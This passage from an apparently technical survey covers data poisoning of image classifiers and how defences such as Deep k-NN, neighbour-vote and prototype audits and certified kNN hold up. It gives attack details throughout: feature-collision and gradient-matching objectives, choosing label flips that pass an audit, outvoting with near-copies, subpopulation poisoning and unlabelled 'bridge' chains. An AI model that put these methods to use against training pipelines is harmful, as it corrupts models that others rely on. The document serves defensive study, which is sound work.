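| Deer with a trigger | Among deer, agrees (reasoning) | Among deer, with or without the trigger, agrees (reasoning) |

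Human reviewers also miss many poisons whose labels look correct. Even if an audit flags a feature-collision poison, a reviewer who sees a deer labelled "deer" will probably return it to the training set. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that had altered images and correct labels.

### How feature collision works

Feature collision is mainly an attack on *transfer learning*, in which a model owner takes an existing feature extractor $\phi$, usually keeps it fixed, and trains a new last layer on top. The attacker chooses a truck $x_t$ that the finished model should misclassify, takes a photograph of a deer $x_b$, and looks for the image

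$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - x_b \rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the features of the altered image towards those of the truck. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the deer, and $\beta$ sets the balance. In training, the last layer learns to classify these features as deer. The truck has almost the same features, so it is also classified as a deer, although the attacker did not alter the truck image.

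Landing one poison almost exactly on the truck is hard if the attacker doesn't know the victim's extractor. The *convex polytope* attack surrounds the truck with several poisons instead. Let $s(h)$ be the last layer's score for "deer" minus its score for "truck" on an example with features $h$. Suppose the truck's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, $h_t = \sum_j c_j h_j$, where the weights are positive and add up to 1. Because the last layer is linear,

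$$s(h_t) = \sum_j c_j\, s(h_j).$$

If the last layer fits the poisoned examples, every term on the right is positive, so the layer must also score "deer" above "truck" for the truck.

The same equation shows why the attack leaves evidence. A last layer trained without the poison classifies the truck correctly, so for that layer $s(h_t)$ is negative. Because the altered deer surround the truck, at least one $s(h_j)$ must also be negative, which puts at least one of those deer on the trucks' side of the boundary. Whether a vote catches the misplaced deer depends on how many there are and how far they have crossed.

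### Deep k-NN

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a defence on this geometry in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. Before training, Deep k-NN deletes any example whose label is less common than some other label among its $k$ nearest neighbours, which it finds by Euclidean distance between neural network features. Apart from its treatment of ties, this is Wilson's edit applied to those features.

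The number of neighbours, $k$, has to be large enough that poisons can't outnumber correctly labelled examples among a poison's neighbours. If the attacker places $n$ poisons around one truck, each has at most $n-1$ others among its neighbours. If the remaining neighbours are all trucks, there are at least $k-n+1$ of them, and they outnumber the poisons whenever $k > 2(n-1)$. Peri and colleagues recommend $k > 2n$, which is slightly stricter. With five poisons and $k = 11$, at most four of a poison's neighbours are labelled "deer" and at least seven are labelled "truck".

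The guarantee weakens if the neighbours belong to several classes. If a neighbourhood contained four poisons labelled "deer", three trucks, two cats and two dogs, "deer" would still be the most common label. Peri and colleagues didn't see this in practice, because their neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes.

An auditor doesn't know $n$, so needs a large $k$. In a test with five poisons in a set of 500 images, 50 per class, the defence came close to its best at about $k = 10$ and stopped every attack once $k$ exceeded 50. Accuracy on ordinary images fell slightly when $k$ passed 100 and sharply beyond 200, because a neighbourhood that large contains so many images from other classes that the vote deletes correctly labelled ones. The paper recommends setting $k$ between one and two times the number of examples in a class. At that size the vote is hardly local, and it comes closer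 to measuring which class's region an example lies in, as the prototype score does.

The defence works less well at these settings when classes differ in size. Suppose there are 50 deer but only 25 trucks, and $k = 100$. Even if all 25 trucks are among a poison's neighbours, most of the other 75 neighbours can be the remaining 49 images labelled "deer", so the defence fails to remove the poison. When Peri and colleagues shrank the chosen image's class, the defence weakened once that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. They fix this by copying the examples of each small class until all classes are the same size, which here means using every truck twice. With copying, the defence worked almost perfectly however small the class was.

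The tests of copying covered only cases where the chosen image belonged to the small class. If "deer" were the small class, the procedure would copy the poisons too. Each poison's nearest neighbours would then be its own duplicates, which have the same label. Copying would hide an accidental labelling error in a small class in the same way.

### The results of 2019

Peri and colleagues made 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons and 102 sets of five convex-polytope poisons, and evaluated the defences only on sets that fooled an undefended model. They set $k$ to 5,000, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, for the feature-collision poisons and to 50 for the convex-polytope poisons.

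| Method | Collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM (an outlier detector) | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

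Deep k-NN stopped every attack, but most of the images it deleted were clean. In a typical polytope test, it removed the five poisoned images and about 21 of the 500 clean ones.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Neither attack was designed to evade a neighbour check, and both place poisons near an image of another class, which is the pattern the check is meant to detect. Peri and colleagues presented their method as a baseline, warned that it might do worse against poisons that don't cluster in this way, and called for attacks that adapt to it.

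The defence also had unusually good features in these experiments, because the extractor was trained only on clean images and the filtering came before any training on the poisoned data. Dey and Islam, by contrast, list Deep k-NN among the defences that use a model trained on poisoned data. An owner who trains from scratch on suspect data would have to get a clean extractor from elsewhere.

The choice of extractor also matters. The attacker made the polytope poisons with six network architectures, and Deep k-NN also caught them on two further architectures. But all eight networks had trained on the same 48,000 images, so this doesn't show that DINOv2 would put the altered pictures in the wrong class. An auditor worried about collisions should run the check in the feature space the new model will use, before training that model. If the new model is just a last layer on top of DINOv2, a collision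 has to happen in DINOv2's space to work, so an audit in that space might detect it.

### Matching gradients instead of features

A later attack, described in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020), does not need the collision. It uses the gradient of the loss, which determines how each training example changes the network's parameters. The easiest way to have a truck image classified as a deer would be to add that image to the training set with the label "deer", but a neighbour check could catch it. *Gradient matching* instead alters a set of real deer images so that together they push the parameters in the same direction as the mislabelled truck would have.

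Write $g_t$ for the gradient that the truck would produce with the label "deer", and $g_i(\Delta_i)$ for the gradient of the $i$-th real deer after a pixel change $\Delta_i$. The attacker chooses the changes to minimise

$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, \; \sum_i g_i(\Delta_i) \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \; \lVert \sum_i g_i(\Delta_i) \rVert},$$

which is zero when the two directions coincide. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount, often 8 or 16 brightness levels. The attacker computes the gradients on a network already trained on clean data, starts from random changes, improves them over 250 steps, and keeps the best of eight attempts.

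$\mathcal{B}$ depends only on the sum of the gradients, so a poisoned deer need not resemble a truck. The gradients cover every layer, whereas a collision involves only the last layer of features. This helps the attack when the victim trains a network from scratch, because the network learns new features in which an old collision no longer exists. Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of CIFAR-10 by up to 16 levels and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. The attack succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 1.25% in the same setting for feature collision and 3.75% for *bullseye polytope*, a refinement of the convex polytope that puts the chosen image near the centre.

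Geiping and colleagues also found that, in the victim's feature space, the poisons were about as far from their class average and from the chosen image as clean examples were, so they showed no sign of a feature collision. An outlier filter that deleted 500 images caught 248 of the 2,000 poisons. It appears to have deleted all 500 from the one class of 5,000 images that contained the poisons, in which case random deletion would have caught about 200. A neighbour vote is a different test, but it would also miss a poisoned deer image that lies among ordinary deer images, because its neighbours would be labelled deer too.

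*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) tested Deep k-NN on 100 poisoned datasets from Geiping and colleagues. The gradient matching attack succeeded on 25 of them with no defence and on 21 after Deep k-NN, a difference that could easily be chance.

### When gradient matching becomes a collision

Gradient matching looks different in transfer learning. If the extractor is fixed, the only gradients that affect the victim are those of the last layer. For an example labelled "deer" with features $h$ and predicted probabilities $p_c$, the gradient for the weights of class $c$ is

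$$(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = \text{deer}])\, h,$$

which is always a multiple of $h$. To imitate the truck's gradients, the poisons' features must therefore add up, with suitable weights, to something that points in the same direction as the truck's features. This is close to what the polytope attacks require.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) found evidence of this in networks with fixed extractors. It compared images by the averages and variances of the signals in each network's intermediate layers. By this measure, the effective poisons made by feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching all overlapped with the chosen image's class. Most of the feature collision poisons that remained with their own class had no effect on the trained model.

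Deep k-NN still did badly there. Among attacks that always succeeded without a defence, 8% of the feature collisions, 48% of the gradient-matching attacks and 66% of the bullseye polytopes still succeeded against it. The poisons probably outvoted the real examples, since 14% of about 500 images is about 70 poisons, and the chosen image's class had 50 clean images. Deep k-NN was generally effective in a similar experiment with less poison. The paper's own method compares an example's layer statistics with the average for each class and deletes the example if another class fits better than its label. About 4% of attacks still worked against this method, which suggests that the mismatch was detectable.

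### The newest evaluation

The most recent test, in *SAGE*, gave Deep k-NN plenty of clean neighbours, with 500 poisons among 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and $k$ equal to the class size of 5,000. The table shows how many poisons Deep k-NN caught on average.

| Largest pixel change | Feature collision | Bullseye polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 34 | 65 | 19 |
| 16 levels | 85 | 176 | 39 |
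| 22 levels | 115 | 219 | 56 |

The counts vary a lot between runs, but the pattern fits the geometry, since larger pixel changes can move an image's features further and so put more of the poisons among the wrong neighbours. The feature collisions left their own class far less often than those of 2019. They were also weak attacks, succeeding only 15% of the time at 8 levels with no defence.

The result for bullseye polytope at 8 levels is more surprising, because deep k-NN missed 87% of the poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. A possible explanation, based on the equation for the polytope, is that only some of the poisons have to cross the boundary, and those may contribute much of the attack's effect.

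Deep k-NN deleted an average of 186 to 188 clean images in each of the nine settings, regardless of the attack or its strength. These false alarms were presumably much the same images each time, pictures that look unusual for their class or were mislabelled by accident. With gradient matching at 8 levels, they made up 91% of everything it deleted.

One set of figures that seems to favour Deep k-NN is probably weak evidence. At 8 levels, the success rate of gradient matching fell from 75% to 10%, although the defence had caught only 19 of 500 poisons. The model's accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 89.7%, a larger drop than the defence should cause by deleting only 0.4% of the images. The defended and undefended models may have been trained differently, which could explain both the lower accuracy and why the attack succeeded less often.

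Defences can also look for these poisons by comparing gradients instead of features. EPIC, from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, repeatedly deletes examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples with the same label. The reasoning is that each effective poison starts from a different image and follows its own path towards the chosen one, so its gradient becomes isolated during training. In that paper, EPIC cut the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to between 0.7% and 2.3%, depending on its settings. The counts in *SAGE* are hard to reconcile with this explanation. At the 8-level setting, EPIC deleted about 19,400 images but caught only 58 of the 500 poisons, whereas deleting the same number at random would have caught about 194. The counts don't separate effective poisons from failures, so the 58 could still be the ones that mattered.

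### Backdoors with correct labels

*SAGE* didn't run Deep k-NN on clean-label backdoors, the bottom row of the table of poison kinds. It did test other defences on four such attacks, each of which put a trigger on 10% of the images in one class. With no defence, the attacks' success rates ranged from about 90% to 94%.

Defences that look for a separate group in the trained model's features had mixed results. Activation clustering reduced the success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 4%, and SPECTRE reduced it to 12%. Both defences left the success rate at about 90% for Wicked-BadNets, which uses a fixed trigger but selects which images of the class to put it on. A poisoned group can therefore stand out inside its class even when every label is right, but the attacker can apparently avoid this by choosing the images carefully.

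*SAGE*'s own method, which compares each image with a few already confirmed as poisoned or clean, reduced the four success rates to between 13% and 46%. By default it needs only two confirmed poisons. The comparison ignores class labels, so it can catch a poisoned image whose label is correct, such as a deer labelled "deer". An attacker could respond by making the poisons less alike, which the paper acknowledges but doesn't test.

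## Hiding among agreeing neighbours

Accidental errors are usually a minority in each neighbourhood, but an attacker can choose where the bad labels go without altering the encoder. An attacker who can only change labels may pick images that already lie among examples of the class they want to assign. One who can add images may add enough to outnumber the correctly labelled ones nearby.

### Flips that already fit in

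Some photographs of dogs have mostly cats as their nearest neighbours in DINOv2's feature space. If an attacker relabels one of them "cat", it agrees with its neighbours and a neighbourhood check keeps it. Dey and Islam counted how many such images each pair of CIFAR-10 classes offers. For an attack that turns class $a$ into class $b$, they take every training image of class $a$ and work out the disagreement score it would have with the label $b$. The *stealthy-flip pool* is the number of images whose score would be at most $\tau$:

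$$\text{pool}_\tau(a \to b) = \#\Big\{\, i \in a \;:\; 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j = b] \;\le\; \tau \Big\}.$$

With $\tau = 0.5$ and $k = 20$, an image counts if at least ten of its neighbours have the label $b$, the minimum needed to avoid deletion under the rule "delete everything above 0.5".

Once the features exist, the count takes seconds and requires no attack or training. But it requires the correct labels $y_j$, which an auditor of suspect data doesn't have, so it is more useful for research than for screening a dataset. Dey and Islam computed it for all 90 ordered pairs of classes. They attacked four of these pairs with FLIP, flipping 1,500 labels each time. The table shows these four pairs and the attack success rate before and after the prototype audit.

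| Attack | Pool | Success with no audit | Success after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

The audit stopped the attack where the pool was empty, but elsewhere the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time. Part of that quarter is ordinary confusion, since even a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of the dogs with the trigger as cats. The size of the pool made no difference once it was above zero, so Dey and Islam claim only to predict whether the attack will survive the audit. They trained models for just one of the 29 pairs (out of 90) with an empty pool, so the prediction that the attack will fail in such pairs rests on a single case.

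The difference is more likely to come from overlap between classes in the encoder's feature space than directly from the pool. The pool probably measures this overlap, which makes wrong labels harder to spot with either class averages or the neighbour vote. A direct effect is unlikely because FLIP did not choose its flips from the pool, and even the largest pool could not hold all 1,500. The audit in the table also used class averages, whereas the pool comes from the neighbour vote.

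### An attacker who knows the audit

Dey and Islam also built an attacker who does choose flips with the audit in mind. This attacker has the encoder, the value of $k$ and the scoring code, and can look up the score of any flip before making it. Let $m_i$ be FLIP's own estimate of how useful it is to flip image $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be the wrong label that FLIP would give it. The attacker picks the set $S$ of flips that solves

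$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S} m_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| = N, \quad \text{score}(i, \ell_i) \le \tau \;\text{ for every } i \in S.$$

This problem is easy to solve exactly. The attacker discards every flip that scores above $\tau$ and takes the $N$ most useful of the rest. Because each flip also changes its neighbours' scores, the attacker repeats the selection three times with the poisoned labels in place.

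On truck to deer, only eight trucks have even two deer among their twenty nearest neighbours, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.9% to 1.7% when the attacker had to keep every score at or below 0.9. On dog to cat, the success rate fell gradually as $\tau$ tightened.

The choice of score matters a great deal on dog to cat. The neighbour vote caught 58.5% of the flips that the attacker placed, but the prototype score, which had performed best in the earlier comparisons, caught only 1.4%. Dey and Islam describe these as percentages of the same flips. If the attacker picked those flips to get past the prototype score, the 58.5% is weak evidence of how well the vote would do against an attacker who targets it. Counting how many flips can get past each score gives a fairer comparison. At the same stealth budget, the attacker could place 579 flips unnoticed by the prototype score and only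 5 unnoticed by the neighbour vote. The gap is very large, although the exact ratio depends on how one matches the budgets, because the two scores have different scales.

Dey and Islam attribute it to the coarseness of the vote. With $k = 20$ the disagreement score has only 21 possible values, so an attacker has no fine gradient to follow. That would matter to an attacker who alters an image little by little, but this one only selects from a fixed list, so only the number of images on the list that pass matters.

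In the dog-to-cat dataset, 92.3% of all images have a prototype score of exactly zero. A dog relabelled "cat" also scores zero as soon as it is slightly more similar to the average cat than to the average dog, even if nearly all its neighbours are dogs. The neighbour vote is harder to pass because the image needs cats around it, and getting halfway there is not enough. A dog with nine cats among its twenty neighbours still scores above 0.5.

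An attack that evades the audit may still fail to plant a working backdoor. In a further test on this pair, Dey and Islam let the audit delete 5% of the data and retrained the model. The attack designed to evade the neighbour vote succeeded 13.8% of the time after the neighbour vote's deletions, and the one designed to evade the prototype score succeeded 24.2% of the time after the prototype score's deletions. The deletions lowered these success rates by only four or five percentage points, so both attacks were weak before the audit began. An attacker who ignored the audit did as well or better, with 53.6% success after a similar number of deletions by the neighbour vote and about 24% after deletions by the prototype score. The label flips that make FLIP effective are apparently not the ones that evade the audit.

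Switching scores didn't help the defender much either. The neighbour vote caught 45.0% of the flips aimed at the prototype score, while the prototype score caught 28.4%. But the resulting models differed by about two points, too little to distinguish from chance in three training runs.

The attacker in these results chooses which labels to change but not what to change them to, and doesn't redesign the attack around the constraint. An attacker who chose the new labels and designed the attack around the constraint might find flips that are both useful and inconspicuous.

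### Outvoting the honest examples

An attacker who can add images can surround a mislabelled image with near-copies that share its label, so the attacker does not need to find misplaced images. In the earlier example of eight photographs, four show cats (A1 to A4) and four show dogs, and A2 is a cat labelled "dog". With $k = 3$, A2's neighbours are the other three cats and its disagreement score is 1. If the attacker adds three near-copies of A2, also labelled "dog", they become its three nearest neighbours and its score drops to 0. Each copy also scores 0, because its nearest neighbours are A2 and the other two copies.

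The correctly labelled cats now look mislabelled. If the copies have the same links as A2, then A1 has six equally close neighbours, four of them labelled "dog". When the audit picks three of the six at random, it gets at least two "dogs" 80% of the time, and it then deletes A1. A3 is equally likely to be deleted, and A4 is slightly more likely because it is also linked to a real dog.

As with Deep k-NN, genuine neighbours outvote a tight cluster of $m$ planted examples only if $k > 2(m-1)$. With $k = 20$, eleven planted examples are therefore enough to avoid being outvoted.

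This arithmetic also casts doubt on Dey and Islam's remark that an empty pool stays empty. They note that flips in the same region shield one another. If eleven trucks were all among one another's twenty nearest neighbours and an attacker relabelled every one of them "deer", each would score exactly 0.5 and survive. An attacker who admits flips one at a time on their individual scores may never find such a group, because no member passes until the others are in place.

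Checking more neighbours forces the attacker to add more examples. They need 101 with $k = 200$ and 501, or about 1% of CIFAR-10, with $k = 1{,}000$. However, a larger $k$ also makes the audit delete larger groups of rare but correctly labelled examples, and it doesn't help when there are too few correctly labelled examples nearby. Around A2 there are only three correctly labelled cats, so the vote is tied with $k = 6$, and with $k = 7$ the neighbours start to include dogs.

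An auditor also has no reliable way to choose $k$. Dey and Islam's neighbour check ranked the flips best with $k = 200$ on truck to deer and $k = 50$ on dog to cat, but finding these values required the true list of flips. They tried three rules that don't need the list, and none was best for both pairs. One rule takes the smallest $k$ for which doubling $k$ hardly changes the set of suspects. It was nearly perfect on truck to deer, but on dog to cat, with a budget of 3% of the data, it chose $k = 1{,}000$ and lost 0.106 in AUPRC.

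### Near-copies can do as much damage as scattered poison

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) proved that, for some simple models, having to bunch poisoned examples together does not weaken an attack. They attacked filters that look for anomalies, including a nearest-neighbour filter that ignores labels and deletes the examples furthest from their fifth-nearest neighbour. A tight group of poisoned examples gets past this filter because each one has others close by.

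Their theorem covers two-class linear classifiers, including logistic regression and support vector machines. A model owner can train such a classifier as the last layer on top of a fixed encoder. The reasoning is simplest for a support vector machine. Its training loss for an example with features $x$ and label $y = \pm 1$ is $\max(0, 1 - y\,\theta \cdot x)$, where $\theta$ holds the weights. An example moves the weights in the direction $yx$ if $y\,\theta \cdot x$ is below 1, and has no effect on them if it is above 1.

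Suppose the attacker replaces all the poisons of one class that push, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $n$ copies of their average $\bar{x}$. The total push is the same because $n\bar{x} = \sum_j x_j$. The copies still push because $y\,\theta \cdot \bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ numbers below 1, so it is also below 1. If the filter accepts a convex region (one that contains every point on the line segment between any two of its points), it also accepts $\bar{x}$. By doing this for both classes, the attacker can train the victim to exactly the same weights with only two distinct points, one for each class.

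Koh and colleagues tested attacks built this way against five filters, one at a time. Each filter deleted 5% of every class, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the data. At their strongest, the attacks raised the error rate of a spam filter trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever filter the defender used. In the first of their three attacks, which moved the points by gradient steps, dropping the nearest-neighbour filter would have made no difference. An older version of that attack, which spread its points out and lacked some other improvements, never raised the Enron error above 10%. Success varied between datasets, and the first attack had almost no effect on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7.

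Koh and colleagues didn't test their attack against a vote on neighbours' labels, but it would probably evade one. On Enron, they added about 124 poisoned emails in two groups. With a small $k$, most of a poisoned email's neighbours would come from its own group, where every email has the same label.

Filters that measure the distance to a class average are harder to fool by bunching, because a few examples hardly move the average. Adding eleven images to a class of 5,000 moves it only about 0.2% of the way towards them. The prototype score should therefore resist outvoting much better than it resists careful selection, and the reverse is true of the neighbour vote. Koh and colleagues still got past the class-average filters by keeping their poisons within the permitted distance.

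Removing duplicates is a natural defence against near-copies. If the auditor keeps only one photograph from each set, A2's score goes back to 1. Koh and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can get past a filter for exact repeats by adding a little random noise to each copy. A filter for *near*-duplicates needs a distance threshold, which has to stay below the usual spacing between honest examples or the filter will delete those too. An attacker can keep the copies just above the threshold and still closer to one another than honest examples are. They can also avoid copying by using different photographs of the same narrow kind of thing.

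### Taking over a subpopulation

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies attackers who deliberately hide poisoned examples among neighbours whose labels agree. A *subpopulation* is a set of inputs that lie close together by some measure, such as green cars or faces of one age group. The attacker wants the model to fail on the whole subpopulation, including new images, and to work normally on everything else, without needing a trigger in the inputs.

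In these experiments, the attacker can't see the training set but has a separate sample of similar data. The attacker trains a network on the sample, uses the network's features to divide the sample into 100 clusters, and picks a cluster to attack. They then give real examples from that cluster the same wrong label and add them to the victim's training data. If the victim's data contains 100 images from the cluster and the attacker adds 50, the poisoning ratio is 0.5.

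On CIFAR-10, adding 126 images to a training set of 25,000 raised the error rate on one cluster by 74 percentage points. At a ratio of 1, error on the five worst-hit clusters rose by an average of 62 points, while accuracy on other images fell by about 1.3 points. On a set of face photographs, 29 images raised the error on one cluster by 50 points. These were the most vulnerable of a hundred clusters, and many others were much harder to attack. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) found a similarly wide spread in vulnerability on census records with stronger attacks. An attacker who clustered the data using a different network's features raised the error by only about 16 points.

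Jagielski and colleagues didn't test a neighbour vote, but their poisoning ratio can be used to estimate roughly how one would perform. At a ratio of 0.5, two thirds of the labels in the cluster are correct, so the vote should catch most of the poisoned examples. At a ratio of 1, the vote is no better than chance, and above 1 it favours the poisoned labels because they are the majority.

They illustrate that last case with a small artificial dataset of three groups of 20 honest points, with 30 poisoned points added to one group. They defended it with TRIM, which repeatedly trains a model and discards the examples it fits worst. The model had already learned the majority label, so TRIM discarded honest points and the damage grew. A neighbour vote would also discard the honest points. If every point in the group has the other 49 as neighbours, an honest point scores $30/49$, or 0.61, and a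 poisoned one scores $20/49$, or 0.41. Deleting every point that scores above 0.5 removes all 20 honest points and keeps all 30 poisoned ones.

The defences gave mixed results on real data. At a ratio of 2, TRIM cut the damage to the worst-hit cluster of faces from 48 points to −2, but the damage to another cluster rose from 24 to 26. Activation clustering found every poisoned face in one test, but it deleted a quarter of the training set to do so, and the damage fell only from 22 points to 19.

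Jagielski and colleagues argue that for some learners no defence of this kind can work. Suppose the data consists of $M$ separate subpopulations, and the learner labels each one using only its own examples. They cite earlier work showing that nearest-neighbour methods behave this way and suggesting that neural networks may too. They prove that, with $n$ training examples, some attack using at most $n/M$ poisons changes the learned model more than half the time. For 50,000 examples and 100 subpopulations, that is at most 500 poisons. If the smallest subpopulation makes up a share $w$ of the data, fewer than $2wn$ poisons are almost always enough.

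The smallest subpopulation has at most $n/M$ examples. Intuitively, when the attacker adds an equal number with the opposite label, the learner has equal evidence for both labels, and nothing in the data shows which examples are poisoned.

Jagielski and colleagues name two limits to this result. Real models don't classify strictly group by group, and accuracy didn't fall to zero on any of the attacked clusters, even at a ratio of 2. The theorem also applies only to defences without human input, so a carefully labelled validation set could reveal the attack if it covers the right subpopulation. Knowledge from outside the dataset can also help distinguish planted labels from correct ones. Zero-shot CLIP, for example, doesn't use the training labels, so planted labels can't change its predictions, however many there are.

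Recording who supplied each example and limiting how much any one source can contribute can also break the symmetry. With one example per contributor and $k = 20$, an attacker would need eleven contributors to hide a cluster. But attackers can often add new sources with little effort. Koh and colleagues remark that getting into the data could be as easy as creating a user account, and Jagielski and colleagues mention a handful of Reddit accounts or Android phones.

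Limits work better where the dataset's owner controls who labels what. If the owner assigns similar images at random among 50 annotators, one dishonest annotator supplies about 2% of the labels in any neighbourhood, however many they flip. Several annotators working together would still be a problem.

### A guarantee for the vote

One can calculate how many examples it takes to change the outcome of a vote. In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this calculation to produce a *certificate*, a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result.

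Suppose the leading label $a$ has $s_a$ votes among an example's $k$ nearest neighbours, and the runner-up $b$ has $s_b$. The attacker may add, remove or modify one training example.

- An added example can enter the list of neighbours, which pushes out the furthest one.
- A removed neighbour makes room for the next example in line.
- A modified example can change its label, move into the list or move out of it.

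In each case at most one of the $k$ votes changes. At worst, a vote for $a$ becomes a vote for $b$, and the lead shrinks by 2. After $e$ changes the count is at worst $s_a - e$ against $s_b + e$, so $a$ still wins as long as

$$s_a - e > s_b + e, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad e \le \left\lceil \frac{s_a - s_b}{2} \right\rceil - 1.$$

If 100 neighbours vote 80 to 20, the lead is 60 and the bound is $30 - 1 = 29$. Twenty-nine changes leave the vote at 51 to 49 or better, whatever the attacker does. The thirtieth could produce a tie, so the bound rises to 30 if the rule for ties favours the leading label. (The proof also needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally distant neighbours, which the attacker's examples can't influence. Jia and colleagues suggest ranking them by a cryptographic hash.)

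The theorem starts from clean data, but auditors have only the data they received, which may be poisoned. The theorem still applies because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in both directions. If the auditor observes a vote of 80 to 20, and the attacker changed at most 29 examples, the clean data would have produced the same winner. So a truck labelled "deer" with 80 trucks and 20 deer around it stays above the 0.5 threshold unless the attacker changes at least 30 other examples.

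The certificate grows with $k$. Votes of 16 to 4, 80 to 20 and 800 to 200 have the same proportions, but the first tolerates only 5 changes and the last tolerates 299. The certificate also grows with the quality of the features, because majorities are bigger when examples of the same class lie closer together. Jia and colleagues measured *certified accuracy*, the accuracy guaranteed under any attack of a given size. With 500 poisoned examples in CIFAR-10, switching from raw pixels to CLIP's features raised certified accuracy by 43.0%.

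The guarantee's most basic limitation is that a stable majority may be wrong. A dog example surrounded by 80 cats can be mislabelled as a cat and match its neighbours without any of their votes changing, so the certificate offers no protection against flips chosen from the stealthy-flip pool.

It also bounds the number of changes needed to take over one neighbourhood, but not the number of neighbourhoods an attacker can take over. If each takes 30 changes, an attacker with 1,500 poisoned examples, 3% of CIFAR-10, could take over fifty separate neighbourhoods of this kind. Certifying each example on its own also overstates what the attacker can do, because it assumes that the attacker can use every allowed change against every example at once. Jia and colleagues found a way to certify several predictions jointly, but only for a variant in which all examples within a fixed radius vote. With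 a fixed number of neighbours, the neighbour lists interact in ways that are hard to analyse.

The encoder has to stay fixed, because if the attacker's examples help to train it, one of them can shift the features of all the other examples and change many votes at once. The guarantee holds for CLIP's features only if the attacker had no influence on CLIP.

$k$ has to stay fixed as well. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that people usually choose $k$ by testing many values on the training data. In their illustration, one poisoned example far from the input changes the best $k$ from 3 to 5, and the five-neighbour vote gives a different answer even though the three nearest neighbours are unchanged. Their method accounts for this choice of $k$, and either proves a prediction safe or finds a set of training examples whose removal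 would change it. On CIFAR-10, allowing for 150 poisoned examples, it settled every test case, while Jia and colleagues' certificate settled 10%. An auditor can avoid the problem by fixing $k$ before seeing the data, but cannot then tune it.

An audit that deletes a fixed share of the data has a similar weakness. Its cut-off depends on every score in the dataset, so an attacker could use up the quota by adding examples with blatantly wrong labels. The subtler poison would then survive, even though its neighbours' votes had not changed.

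The argument that one change affects one vote holds only when the audit compares each example with its immediate neighbours. Label propagation spreads labels over many steps, so a short chain of inserted examples can carry a label from one group into another.

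## Adding examples that join two classes

A *bridge* is a chain of inserted examples, each similar to the next, that joins two previously separate groups. The inserted examples don't need labels. The disagreement score compares an example's label with those of its neighbours, so it can't be computed for an unlabelled photograph. But the photograph still has links in the similarity graph, and labels propagate along them. An attacker who can only upload unlabelled images can therefore change the neighbourhoods without changing a label or poisoning the encoder.

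### Ten short links in place of a long one

The calculation below uses a made-up example. Suppose the link between two examples a distance $d$ apart has weight $\exp(-d^2/2s^2)$, where $s$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Three photographs lie on a straight line. The first shows a deer and is labelled "deer". The second, T, is an unlabelled photograph of a truck, $10s$ from the first. The third shows a truck and is labelled "truck", and it lies $3s$ beyond T.

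The link between the deer and T has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, while the link between T and the labelled truck has a weight of 0.011. In the harmonic solution, an unlabelled example takes the weighted average of its neighbours' values. With $+1$ for deer and $-1$ for truck, T gets a value of $-1$ to 19 decimal places.

Now an attacker adds nine unlabelled examples, evenly spaced between the deer and T. This creates ten links of length $s$, each with a weight of 0.61. If we count only the links between consecutive examples, every example on the bridge takes the average of the two beside it, so the values fall in ten equal steps from $+1$ at the deer to $f_T$ at T. T then has to balance the last example on the bridge against the labelled truck:

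$$0.61 \times \frac{1 - f_T}{10} = 0.011 \times (f_T + 1).$$

The ten links act like a single link with a tenth of the weight, about 0.06. The solution is $f_T = +0.69$, so the method classifies the truck as a deer. A random walk from T now ends at the deer about 85% of the time. (The longer links, which skip one or more examples, would nearly double the strength of the bridge.)

The table shows how the result depends on the details.

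| Situation | Strength of route to "deer" | Strength of route to "truck" | Value of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bridge | $2 \times 10^{-22}$ | 0.011 | −1.00 |
| Nine bridge examples | 0.061 | 0.011 | +0.69 |
| Same, with three adjacent bridge examples deleted | 0.0003 | 0.011 | −0.94 |
| Nine bridge examples, labelled truck only $s$ from T | 0.061 | 0.61 | −0.82 |
| Nine bridge examples, $s$ halved but all positions unchanged | 0.014 | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | +1.00 |

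A chain is about as strong as its weakest link, so a defender can break the bridge without finding every example in it. A correctly labelled example close to T also protects T. Making the similarity measure stricter by halving $s$ helps the attacker, because it weakens the long link to the labelled truck far more than the short links of the bridge, although it weakens them all.

### Why a one-step vote is less exposed

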